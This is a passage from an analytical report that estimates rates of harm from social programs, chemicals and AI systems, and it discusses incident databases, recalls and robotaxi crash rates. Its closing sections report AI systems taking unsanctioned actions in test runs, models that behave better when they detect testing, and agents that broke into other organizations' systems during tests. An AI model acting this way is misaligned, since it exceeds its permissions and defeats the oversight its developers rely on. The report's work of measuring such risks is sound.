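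The evidence on crime is weaker than it first appears, because it covers only men with criminal records. Those percentages correspond to about 142 treated men and 123 controls with two or more crimes, or 56 and 49 percent of all 253 men in each group. A simple test that ignores the pairing gives about a 9 percent probability of a gap at least that large by chance. The gap in undesirable outcomes is harder to attribute to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 percentage points. The coin tosses may also have slightly favored the control group. Welsh and colleagues cite an analysis in which the control boys started out better off on 19 of 20 measures, though the differences were small.

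The latest follow-up did not confirm the finding about early death. By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died, and Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference in when or how the two groups died. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before 40. This doesn't rule out harm, because the estimated death rate was 18 percent higher in the treated group, with a confidence interval from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. As of 2022, researchers were still studying whether the program affected crime in later life.

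Nobody knows why the program might have done harm. McCord first suggested that it raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them. She later argued that boys had encouraged each other's bad behavior at summer camp, an explanation that *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) also discusses. But counselors chose which boys went to camp, so the campers may have been at higher risk already.

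Without a control group, people would probably have remembered the program as a success. About 70 percent of the treated boys had never appeared in court by 1948, compared with 72 percent of the controls. McCord reports that the men's own judgments suggested the program had helped them, and the group NZ Skeptics says about two thirds found it helpful.

### Harmful results in 574 studies

McCord's follow-up became a standard warning about good intentions, but one program isn't enough to estimate how often social programs cause harm. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, looked for harmful effects in 15 reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, an organization that combines the results of studies of social programs. The reviews covered 574 studies of crime prevention programs aimed at individuals. Every study had a control group and measurements from before and after the program.

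Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if participants had significantly worse results for crime or delinquency than the control group. When a study had several follow-ups, they used the latest. Of 645 effects, 232 (36 percent) were beneficial, 391 (61 percent) were not significant, and 22 (3.4 percent) were harmful. Each harmful effect came from a different study, so the rate per study was 3.8 percent.

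The Cambridge-Somerville study is not among the 22 because none of the 15 reviews included it. Welsh and Rocque also left out the Adolescent Transitions Program, the other well-known harmful case, and chose not to add either one afterwards. This avoided selecting studies by their outcome, though including both would have raised the rate per study only from 3.8 to 4.2 percent.

The timing of follow-ups could matter more. Under Welsh and Rocque's rules, the Cambridge-Somerville program would have counted as having no significant effect in 1948 and 1956. Follow-ups of only 6 or 12 months are normal in this field. Longer follow-up can also make an apparent harm disappear. In a Montréal study, mothers of treated boys reported more delinquency three years after the program, but later follow-ups found no harmful effect.

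### Harm, no effect and chance

As in medicine, an ineffective program is not necessarily harmful, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's program registry, rates ineffective and harmful programs separately. Counting nonsignificant effects as harmful would greatly raise the rate of harm in Welsh and Rocque's results, to 64 percent of effects.

A harmful program can produce a result that isn't statistically significant. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a control group reoffend, compared with 50 of 100 in a program. This 10-point gap is as large as the gap in undesirable outcomes in McCord's study, but it isn't significant with so few people, so the program would count as having no effect.

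Chance can also make a harmless program look harmful. Researchers usually call a difference significant if a program with no effect would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. Half of these false findings will be of harm, so about 25 of every 1,000 programs with no effect will appear significantly harmful. The table shows how many harmful results Welsh and Rocque could have expected if none of the programs had any effect.

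| Type of program | Effects measured | Harmful effects found | Harmful effects expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug courts | 154 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Scared Straight (prison visits meant to deter young people) | 7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Second responders (follow-up visits after reports of family violence) | 15 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Custodial compared with noncustodial sentences | 27 | 2 | 0.7 |
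| Anti-bullying programs | 82 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 11 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Seven other types | 251 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Total | 645 | 22 | 16.1 |

Chance could account for most of the harmful results for drug courts, but it is a poor explanation for those of Scared Straight. If none of the seven Scared Straight programs had any effect, the probability of two or more harmful results would be about 1 percent. Boot camps also had far more harmful results than chance would predict. However, 19 of the 22 studies that found harm did not assign people at random, so some of the programs may have enrolled people who were already more likely to reoffend.

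The total of 16 is too high as an estimate of false findings, because many of the programs clearly worked. Useless programs would have produced only about 16 beneficial results, not 232, and a program that works will rarely look harmful by chance. A better estimate also needs *w*, the probability that a study detects a real effect:

harmful results = 0.025 × useless programs + *w* × harmful programs

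The same equation applies to beneficial results, with beneficial programs in place of harmful ones. If each effect stands for one program, the three groups of programs add up to 645. About 17 programs (2.6 percent) were truly harmful if *w* is 0.8, and about 36 (5.6 percent) if *w* is 0.5. The observed 3.4 percent could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how well the studies detected real effects.

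### Programs and results that never enter the count

Welsh and Rocque's rate covers only programs that had fairly rigorous evaluations. Unevaluated programs might be more harmful, if careful organizations are more willing to test their work, or less harmful, if funders mainly order evaluations of programs that worry them.

The effect of selective publication is easier to predict. Journals probably contain too few bad results, as in medicine. Suppose 1,000 evaluations find 360 benefits, 600 insignificant effects and 40 harms. If journals publish 80 percent of the benefits, 40 percent of the insignificant effects and 20 percent of the harms, the rate of harm will be about 1.5 percent among published evaluations, compared with 4 percent among all evaluations.

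McCord (2003) described "a code of silence about adverse effects" and suggested that people feared one harmful program would discredit all the others. Of the 22 studies with harmful effects that Welsh and Rocque found, 15 were unpublished, mostly government reports and dissertations. This shows why searching outside journals is important, but it doesn't alone show that journals avoid harmful results. If two thirds of all the studies were unpublished, about 15 of these 22 would be expected to be unpublished even if journals didn't avoid harmful results.

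Better evidence of selective publication comes from nudges, which are small changes to how people see a choice, such as a reworded letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two large American "nudge units" that worked with government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

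This shows how misleading published trials can be about an intervention's average effect, even when each trial is randomized. It doesn't provide a rate of harm, since a reminder that fails to increase vaccinations hasn't injured anyone. Campbell reviews reduce the bias in published trials by searching for unpublished studies, though they can't include results that nobody wrote up.

### Whose outcomes count

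Welsh and Rocque measured only crime, so they would have missed harms such as depression. In *Do no harm*, Foulkes and Stringaris warn that some school mental health programs increase distress compared with control activities. For example, the medical news site MDedge describes an Australian trial of eight weekly therapy sessions that taught pupils aged about 13 to manage their emotions, with 598 pupils in the program and 566 in the control group. Those who took the sessions reported more depression and anxiety.

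Police stops show that the same program can have good results for one group and bad results for another. Weisburd, Petersen and Fay (2024), in *The evidence shows that stop and frisk should not be implemented as…*, summarize their review of 40 studies, mostly American, of police stopping and questioning pedestrians. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas where police used these stops, compared with areas where they didn't. But people the police had stopped had 46 percent higher odds of a mental health problem, and 36 percent higher odds of a physical one, than people they hadn't stopped. Those who had been stopped also reported committing more crime.

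The evidence of harm to individuals is less certain than these figures suggest, because police choose whom to stop and may be more likely to stop people who already have problems or commit crimes. The evidence on self-reported crime also comes from only four studies. Weisburd and colleagues still consider the harms serious enough to argue against widespread use of stops, partly because other police strategies seem to reduce crime at least as much with less risk.

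Even if the stops caused all of the measured differences, whether they did more good than harm would depend on how many people police stopped. Suppose a neighborhood has 1,000 crimes a year, and stops prevent 130 of them. If police stop 500 people, 20 percent of whom would otherwise have had a mental health problem, the higher odds mean about 34 more people would have one. If they stop 2,000 people, about 135 more would. Residents whom police never stop get some of the benefit without this added risk.

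Welsh and Rocque would not have counted the fall in neighborhood crime, because they excluded programs aimed at places. But if they had included a study of the people stopped, an increase in self-reported crime could have counted as harmful. Someone counting harmful AI deployments would also have to choose whose outcomes to count, for example when a fraud detection system protects most bank customers but wrongly freezes the accounts of a few.

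### Similarities to AI deployments

Like Cabot's counselors, an AI tutor or companion offers personal help over a long period. In both cases, people can like the help whether or not it does them good, and the outcomes that matter have many other causes. Social programs may be a better reference class for such products than approved drugs, since neither the programs nor the products usually need a regulator's approval.

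AI developers are in a much better position to detect small harms. If an AI product raised the share of users with some serious problem from 1 to 1.1 percent, a randomized comparison with a million people in each group would almost certainly detect the increase, while a study the size of Cambridge-Somerville would almost certainly miss it. But the developer would have to measure that problem, perhaps months later, and not just ask users whether they liked the product.

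A rate of harm per program, like a rate per drug, doesn't account for how many people are affected. The harmful programs for adults that Welsh and Rocque found averaged about 830 people per study, while a single update to a popular chatbot can reach millions.

The comparison is weakest for AI agents that act on computer systems. An agent that deletes a company's files causes a distinct accident that somebody can usually trace, whereas the harms in Welsh and Rocque's count are differences between group averages. The 3.8 percent is the share of studies whose participants did significantly worse on average, so it does not estimate how often AI agents will have accidents.

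## Rates of harm from chemicals

Chemicals are the third class of precedents that people often compare with AI, and the one with the least reliable denominator. Tens of thousands are in use, but researchers have fully tested only a small share, often choosing those they already suspected were dangerous. Dividing the number known to be harmful by the number in use therefore probably understates the rate of harm, while dividing by the number tested probably overstates it.

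### Registered substances and substances of concern

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. In December 2019 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) published a map of about 21,700 registered substances, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss nonprofit. ECHA also keeps a "candidate list" of substances of very high concern, which can harm people or the environment. AIHA's *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026) reports that this list had 253 entries in February 2026, equal to about 1.2 percent of the number of substances on the 2019 map.

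This percentage measures regulation as much as harm, because a substance joins the list only after officials have examined it and agreed to add it. One of the two latest additions was n-hexane, a solvent that doctors had linked to nerve damage in factory workers by the 1970s. An analyst using the list would have counted it as harmless until this year. ECHA acknowledged in *Mapping the chemical universe* (2019) that it had not yet decided what to do about thousands of registered substances. A July 2026 notice on Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, still describes the number of substances awaiting full evaluation as a challenge.

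The number of entries is also only an approximate count of dangerous chemicals. Recyclingportal's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* notes that some entries cover whole groups, so the list affects more than 253 chemicals. But a listed substance may injure nobody if factories handle it carefully. Listing obliges suppliers to pass on safety information but does not ban the substance.

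Companies can register a chemical without officials checking its safety data. According to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*, ECHA had by then checked more than 30 percent of the substances that companies registered before 2019 in volumes of at least 100 tonnes a year. These checks establish whether a company has supplied the required data, not whether the substance is safe. Britain now runs its own register. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* explains that most of the files companies had submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data, because transitional rules still allowed companies to submit so little.

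Suppose officials had properly assessed 30 percent of the 21,700 substances and found all 253 entries among them. If the other 70 percent were dangerous at the same rate, the true share of dangerous substances would be about 3.9 percent. If officials had examined every dangerous substance first, it would be 1.2 percent. The true share therefore depends on how well officials guess which substances to examine, which nobody can work out from the list.

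### Cancer tests on rats and mice

Animal tests offer a rare measurement of how much choosing chemicals on suspicion of harm biases a sample. In the standard cancer test, researchers give a chemical to male and female rats and mice for about two years and compare their tumors with those of untreated animals. *Long-term chemical carcinogenesis bioassays predict human cancer hazards* (1999) estimates that researchers had run only about 1,500 to 2,000 such tests in total.

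Fung, Barrett and Huff (1995), in *The carcinogenesis bioassay in perspective*, analyzed 400 chemicals that two US government programs had tested. Of these, 210 (52 percent) caused cancer in at least one organ in at least one of the four groups of animals. The programs had chosen 267 of the 400 as suspected carcinogens, and the other 133 only because companies made large amounts of them or many people came into contact with them. The 52 percent figure therefore doesn't show that half of all chemicals cause cancer in rodents.

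| Why the programs tested the chemical | Number | Cancer in at least one group | Cancer in both species | Known or probable human carcinogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 267 | 68% | 31% | 5.6% |
| Production or exposure | 133 | 20% | 6.8% | 0% |
| All chemicals | 400 | 52% | 23% | 3.8% |

The last column uses the classification of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. Fung and colleagues report the 68 percent figure, although their count of 187 out of 267 comes to 70 percent.

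We can use these results to estimate how much more likely the programs were to test a chemical that causes cancer than one that doesn't, which is close to the earlier *a*/*b*. If the 133 chemicals are typical of all chemicals, the true odds of causing cancer in both species are 9 to 124, or about 0.07. The odds among all 400 are 92 to 308, or about 0.3, so the ratio is about 4. The looser standard of cancer in at least one group also gives a ratio of about 4.

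This ratio is well below the range of 10 to a few hundred that seemed reasonable for famous cases. A lower ratio makes sense because officials choose which chemicals to test before they know the results, and the harmless chemicals stay in the count. Even this mild selection raises the apparent rate from about 7 percent to 23 percent.

But the 133 chemicals may not be typical. Companies may have dropped some dangerous chemicals before large-scale production, which would make the remaining ones safer than average. The group is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 6.8 percent figure runs from about 4 to 12 percent. Fung and colleagues predicted that less than 5 to 10 percent of the 75,000 chemicals then in commercial use would be likely to cause cancer in people. That is at most 7,500 chemicals, whereas applying the 52 percent figure to all 75,000 would give 39,000.

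The stricter standard is probably better for estimating a rate. If each of the four groups of animals had a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive, about 10 percent of harmless chemicals would appear to cause cancer in at least one group. Far fewer would appear to do so in both species.

IARC's evaluations have a similar selection problem. *Prioritizing Chemicals for Risk Assessment Using Chemoinformatics* (Guha, Guyton and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency has evaluated nearly 1,000 agents since 1971, typically choosing them on the basis of public nominations, expert advice, existing cancer data and importance to public health. A chemical that nobody has worried about is unlikely to be among them. Testing chemicals drawn at random from the register, as Hammitt and colleagues did in scoring a random sample of risks, would avoid the problem, but each cancer test takes years.

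### High doses and missed cancers

Even the rate for chemicals that nobody suspected may be too high, because the tests use very large doses. A test group usually has only about 50 animals, so a chemical that gave cancer to one animal in 1,000 would cause no extra tumors in 95 percent of such groups. Researchers compensate by using the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the most that animals can take for life without serious poisoning. This is typically orders of magnitude more than people encounter in the environment (Lin, Gold and Freedman 1995, *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance*).

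The biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleague Lois Gold argued that a near-toxic dose of a chemical can itself cause cancer. The dose kills cells, other cells divide to replace them, and each division is another chance for a mutation. If this is how a chemical causes tumors, a dose too low to kill cells may be harmless. Ames and Gold also found that about half of the natural chemicals tested caused cancer in rodents, so the high rate was not unique to industrial products. In the 1996 paper *Cancer Prevention, Rodent High-Dose Cancer Tests, and Risk Assessment*, they and a coauthor attributed most human cancer to smoking, unbalanced diets, chronic infections and hormones. They thought past exposure at work might account for a few percent, mainly in smokers exposed to asbestos.

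*Goodbye to the bioassay*, a 2018 article, takes this argument further, claiming that researchers could make virtually any chemical cause cancer in rodents under the extreme conditions of the test. Fung and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since about 80 percent of the chemicals chosen for production or exposure caused no cancer, even at the maximum tolerated dose. High doses also don't easily explain the gap between 68 and 20 percent, because the programs tested suspected and unsuspected chemicals in the same way, but they may explain why the lower figure is as high as 20 percent. The US National Academies took an intermediate position in 1993, concluding that the maximum dose is the most likely to produce tumors, which may or may not be relevant to human exposure.

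The tests can also miss cancers. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, object that most tests begin several weeks after birth and stop after two years. They recommend exposing animals from before birth until they are 30 months old or die naturally. A test that begins after birth would miss a harm like that of DES, which injured daughters exposed to it in the womb. Chemicals also cause harms other than cancer, and feeding chlorofluorocarbons to rats would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

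It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007) attributes the long disagreement over these tests mainly to uncertainty about applying animal results to people. Lin and colleagues note that there are too few human data to check most of the predictions. The 5 to 10 percent figure is therefore an informed guess about cancer, and it could be too high or too low.

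### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Selection on suspicion would matter even more if the suspicions were usually baseless, because an analyst who counted every suspected chemical as harmful would then greatly overestimate the rate of harm. Critics of environmental regulation have often claimed that such suspicions are baseless. The European Environment Agency's first report on ignored warnings, published in 2001, covered only real harms, so it did not test this claim. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. The agency returned to the question in a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

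*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, builds on a study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had described as overregulation. They found 88, compared each with later scientific reviews, and accepted only four as false alarms.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
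|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The sweetener saccharin is the only industrial chemical among the four false alarms. It caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears irrelevant to humans, the kind of error that critics of rodent tests worry about. The other three cases were American reluctance to allow food irradiation, a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and a mass vaccination program in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.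 The vaccination program itself caused iatrogenic harm. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

Most of the 88 cases came from four works, largely by people who thought that the public and regulators worry too much. These critics had a strong incentive to pick convincing examples, so the fact that 28 of the 88 risks were real is strong evidence against their view. The supposed false alarms included asbestos in schools and Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump.

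But critics compiled this list, and it is not a sample of all alarms, so 4 out of 88 is not the share of alarms that are false. Critics may have overlooked other false alarms, especially about minor chemicals that companies quietly stopped selling and scientists then stopped studying. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their data can't establish this because they did not count ignored warnings in the same way.

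The definition also keeps the number low. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve action by regulators, and scientists had to have at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The first condition excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine, although large studies found no link to autism. The second is hard to meet because it requires evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner mention that IARC had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

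Hansen and Tickner count a risk as real even if it was smaller than people had feared. For example, critics argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, even though a 1996 government assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how it is defined. The four false alarms are 4.5 percent of all 88 cases but 12.5 percent of the 32 that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real or false. If all the uncertain cases proved harmless, the share of the 88 would rise to 41 percent. Also counting all the alarms that led to no regulation would raise it to 53 percent, but that is too high because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Hansen and Tickner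 accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The study shows that an accusation is decent evidence of danger, even when critics have singled it out as foolish. It is much less useful for estimating the rate of harm from chemicals that nobody has accused of causing harm, which are the large majority.

### How far chemicals resemble AI

Companies release both chemicals and AI systems widely before anyone has tested them fully, and people can be exposed to either without knowing it. People swallow traces of a preservative, for example, and an AI system may screen a job applicant who has never heard of it. For accidents involving this kind of exposure, chemicals are a closer match to AI than approved drugs, which patients usually know they are taking.

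A chemical stays the same wherever people use it, so a good test of it remains valid for decades. But developers keep changing their AI models, and a model's behavior depends on what users ask it to do. Some chemicals also remain in soil and in people's bodies long after a ban, whereas a company can switch off an AI model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers. The company can't switch off copies of a model whose weights it has released.

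AI developers can test the product itself, so they don't need a substitute species. But some of their tests resemble animal tests at the maximum tolerated dose, because testers put a model in extreme situations to see whether it will do something dangerous. A failure in such a test shows that the model can cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often the model will do so in ordinary use.

The rates for chemicals have the same limitation. They give the share of substances that can cause cancer, whether or not anyone has fallen ill, whereas an AI accident is a harm that has happened. The 5 to 10 percent would correspond to the share of AI systems that can cause a serious accident, which could be far larger than the share that ever cause one.

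## What AI's own accident record can show

Drugs, social programs and chemicals are only analogies for AI, so the obvious alternative is to count the accidents that AI systems have caused. This works best where somebody also counts the uses that caused no harm, as with driverless cars. The largest public collections of AI incidents lack that count because they draw mainly on news reports.

### How the main databases collect cases

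The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors supplied 84 percent of the database's 5,866 submissions, so the interests of a fairly small group affect what it contains. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that AIAAIC, a similar collection, also draws mainly on news and trade media.

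The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor takes its cases from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could; and events that are neither.

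In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The database's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, and the monitor now lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

None of these figures is a count of AI accidents. The OECD's hazards include a German startup that raised $30 million for military drone software, though the monitor's entry reports no harm from it. The AI Incident Database includes deliberate misuse, and an older analysis in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51 percent of its incidents as intentional. Of the 148 entries editors added from May through July 2026, 64 concerned scams, political influence operations or sexual images, and most of those 64 were deliberate.

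The databases also miss many accidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps a harm must pass before it becomes an entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize AI's role, make a record and tell others, and then the report has to reach the database and qualify as relevant. If 70 percent of the harms reaching each of these six steps passed it, only about 12 percent would enter the database. The real percentages are unknown, and they differ by type of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash is very likely to be entered, while the harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes people in certain neighborhoods probably isn't. Medicine has a similar problem with unreported drug reactions, even though regulators have run reporting systems for decades.

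Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one database has 100 accidents of some type, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database contains 40 percent of the first one's cases. If its 80 cases are also 40 percent of all such accidents, there are 200 in total. This calculation assumes that accidents in one database are no more likely than others to appear in the second. Mengesha and colleagues think the two AI databases probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, though they did not measure the overlap. If only 200 of 1,000 accidents reached the news, two databases compiled from the news could produce these same figures, and the estimate would miss the other 800.

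### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how many of the harms somebody records:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The table shows four hypothetical ways for a count to double from 100 to 200.

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
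|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more attention | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, more dangerous systems | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, safer systems but much more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

The number of recorded incidents has risen quickly. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives a total of 759 incidents for September 2024, about half the number in early 2026. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. But AI use also grew quickly. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024, from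 140 million to 300 million. A 50 percent rise in incidents therefore need not mean that AI became more dangerous, though this comparison can't show that it became safer, because many incidents don't involve chatbots.

Editors' choices also affect the count. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 through January 2026 and 148 from May through July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Those 15 entries equal more than a third of the increase between the two periods. Other entries in the batch describe events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

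According to the OECD monitor, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share partly corrects for growing media interest in AI, but the denominator is news coverage rather than use. A wave of stories about AI investment would lower the share without making any product safer. Coverage also moves between topics. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gained relative coverage while others declined.

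Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm among American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the totals from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published results on how often its models responded badly in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number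 of bad responses grew by about two-thirds, while the rate per conversation fell from 60 to 33 percent.

The fall in the rate is uncertain. Allowing for rough errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10 percent probability that harm per use rose. In the remaining 32 percent of cases, the trend was too weak to classify. The 60 percent figure may also be too high for ordinary conversations, since OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging ones. A bad response doesn't necessarily injure anyone, so these millions of conversations can't all be counted as AI accidents.

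### Dividing the same record by different groups of companies

The share of AI companies with a serious incident depends heavily on which companies are counted. In 2023, as a step toward estimating extinction risk, Freitas-Groff searched the AI Incident Database for "critical" incidents, meaning events that killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests, or nearly did either. He found that 0.034 percent of the AI companies that had existed since 1982 had a reported critical incident, compared with 11.1 percent of major AI companies, a rate about 320 times as high.

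His other figures imply that these rates represent about 5 of roughly 14,400 companies and 1 of 9 major ones. Most of the 14,400 were presumably small firms whose products few people used, so they had little opportunity to cause a critical incident. The rate for major companies avoids that problem, but it is based on a single company, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to about 48 percent.

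Freitas-Groff also calculated the probability of at least one critical incident if the companies' histories were repeated at the same rates. It was 99.3 percent for all AI companies and 65.4 percent for the major ones. The probability is higher for all AI companies, despite their lower rate per company, because there are many more of them. A government concerned with the whole industry and an investor concerned with one firm could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

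Both rates include events other than accidents. A company is also a poor unit of exposure, because one may sell a single product for a year while another runs dozens of services for decades.

### Medical devices and driverless cars

Regulators' records allow better estimates for a few kinds of AI. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, followed 950 devices authorized through November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

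These devices form a complete cohort. But a recall can mean a software correction and doesn't require that anyone was hurt, so 6.3 percent is not the share of devices that injured patients. It may also understate the lifetime recall rate, since many of the devices had been on sale for only a year or two. The closest figures for drugs are the 1.35 percent that left the market for safety reasons and the 32 percent that had any safety event. A device recall is often less drastic than a drug withdrawal, so comparing 6.3 percent directly with 1.35 percent is misleading.

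Driverless cars have an even better denominator, because companies know how far their cars have driven. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The paper went through peer review, but the researchers had an interest in the result. It covered only places where Waymo chose to operate, so the rate may not hold in heavy snow or on country roads.

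At least six of the AI Incident Database's entries from May through July 2026 concern Waymo, including one about a robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Such entries can show how the cars fail, but they can't be used on their own to work out how often that happens.

Even 56.7 million miles is too few to measure a death rate. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had passed 200 million miles, according to Mengesha and colleagues. At the human rate, that distance would bring about 2.4 deaths on average, with a 9 percent chance of none. A company with no deaths in 200 million miles would therefore have decent but inconclusive evidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

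These rates are good evidence about the products they cover, but they don't transfer easily to other kinds of AI. Crashes are usually obvious, and regulators require companies to report many of them. AI agents also have no comparable unit of use, because an agent may correct a spelling mistake in one session and change a company's payment system in the next.

### Unsanctioned actions in test runs

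Tests also have a known denominator, the number of runs. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 percent. If the same tests were repeated many times, the share would probably be between about 4.5 and 14 percent.

That interval covers only chance variation within the tests, not the differences between tests and ordinary use, which are probably much larger. In a test, evaluators choose the task, the tools and the safeguards. If only 1 in 1,000 real tasks gave a system a similar opportunity to do something unsanctioned, and it behaved as it did in the tests, it would take an unsanctioned action in about 1 in 12,000 tasks. At that rate, a service that handled a million tasks a day would still have about 82 such actions daily.

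The test result could also understate how often AI models take unsanctioned actions in similar real situations, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better. An unsanctioned action is also not necessarily an accident. An agent that reads a file without permission may do no damage, while one that deletes the file could do a great deal. To turn the test result into an accident rate, researchers would need to know how often similar opportunities arise in real use and how often the resulting actions cause harm.

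### Accidents inside AI laboratories

Accidents during development are especially likely to be missing from public databases. In MIT's analysis, only 2 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database occurred before deployment. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, so the public usually depends on companies to report their own accidents.

Two cases from 2026 show how much the timing of disclosure can vary. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems that had ended three days earlier. OpenAI found on July 20 that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed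 and announced it, while some of the intrusions by Anthropic's models became public only when the developer disclosed them months later.

Delays like this make recent months look safer than they were. Anyone who counted laboratory accidents at the end of June would have missed the intrusions from April. Delays can also create a false surge when several old cases become public together. The AI Incident Database adds a further delay. An internal AI agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data in an incident that the database dates to March 18, 2026, but editors did not add the entry until May or later.

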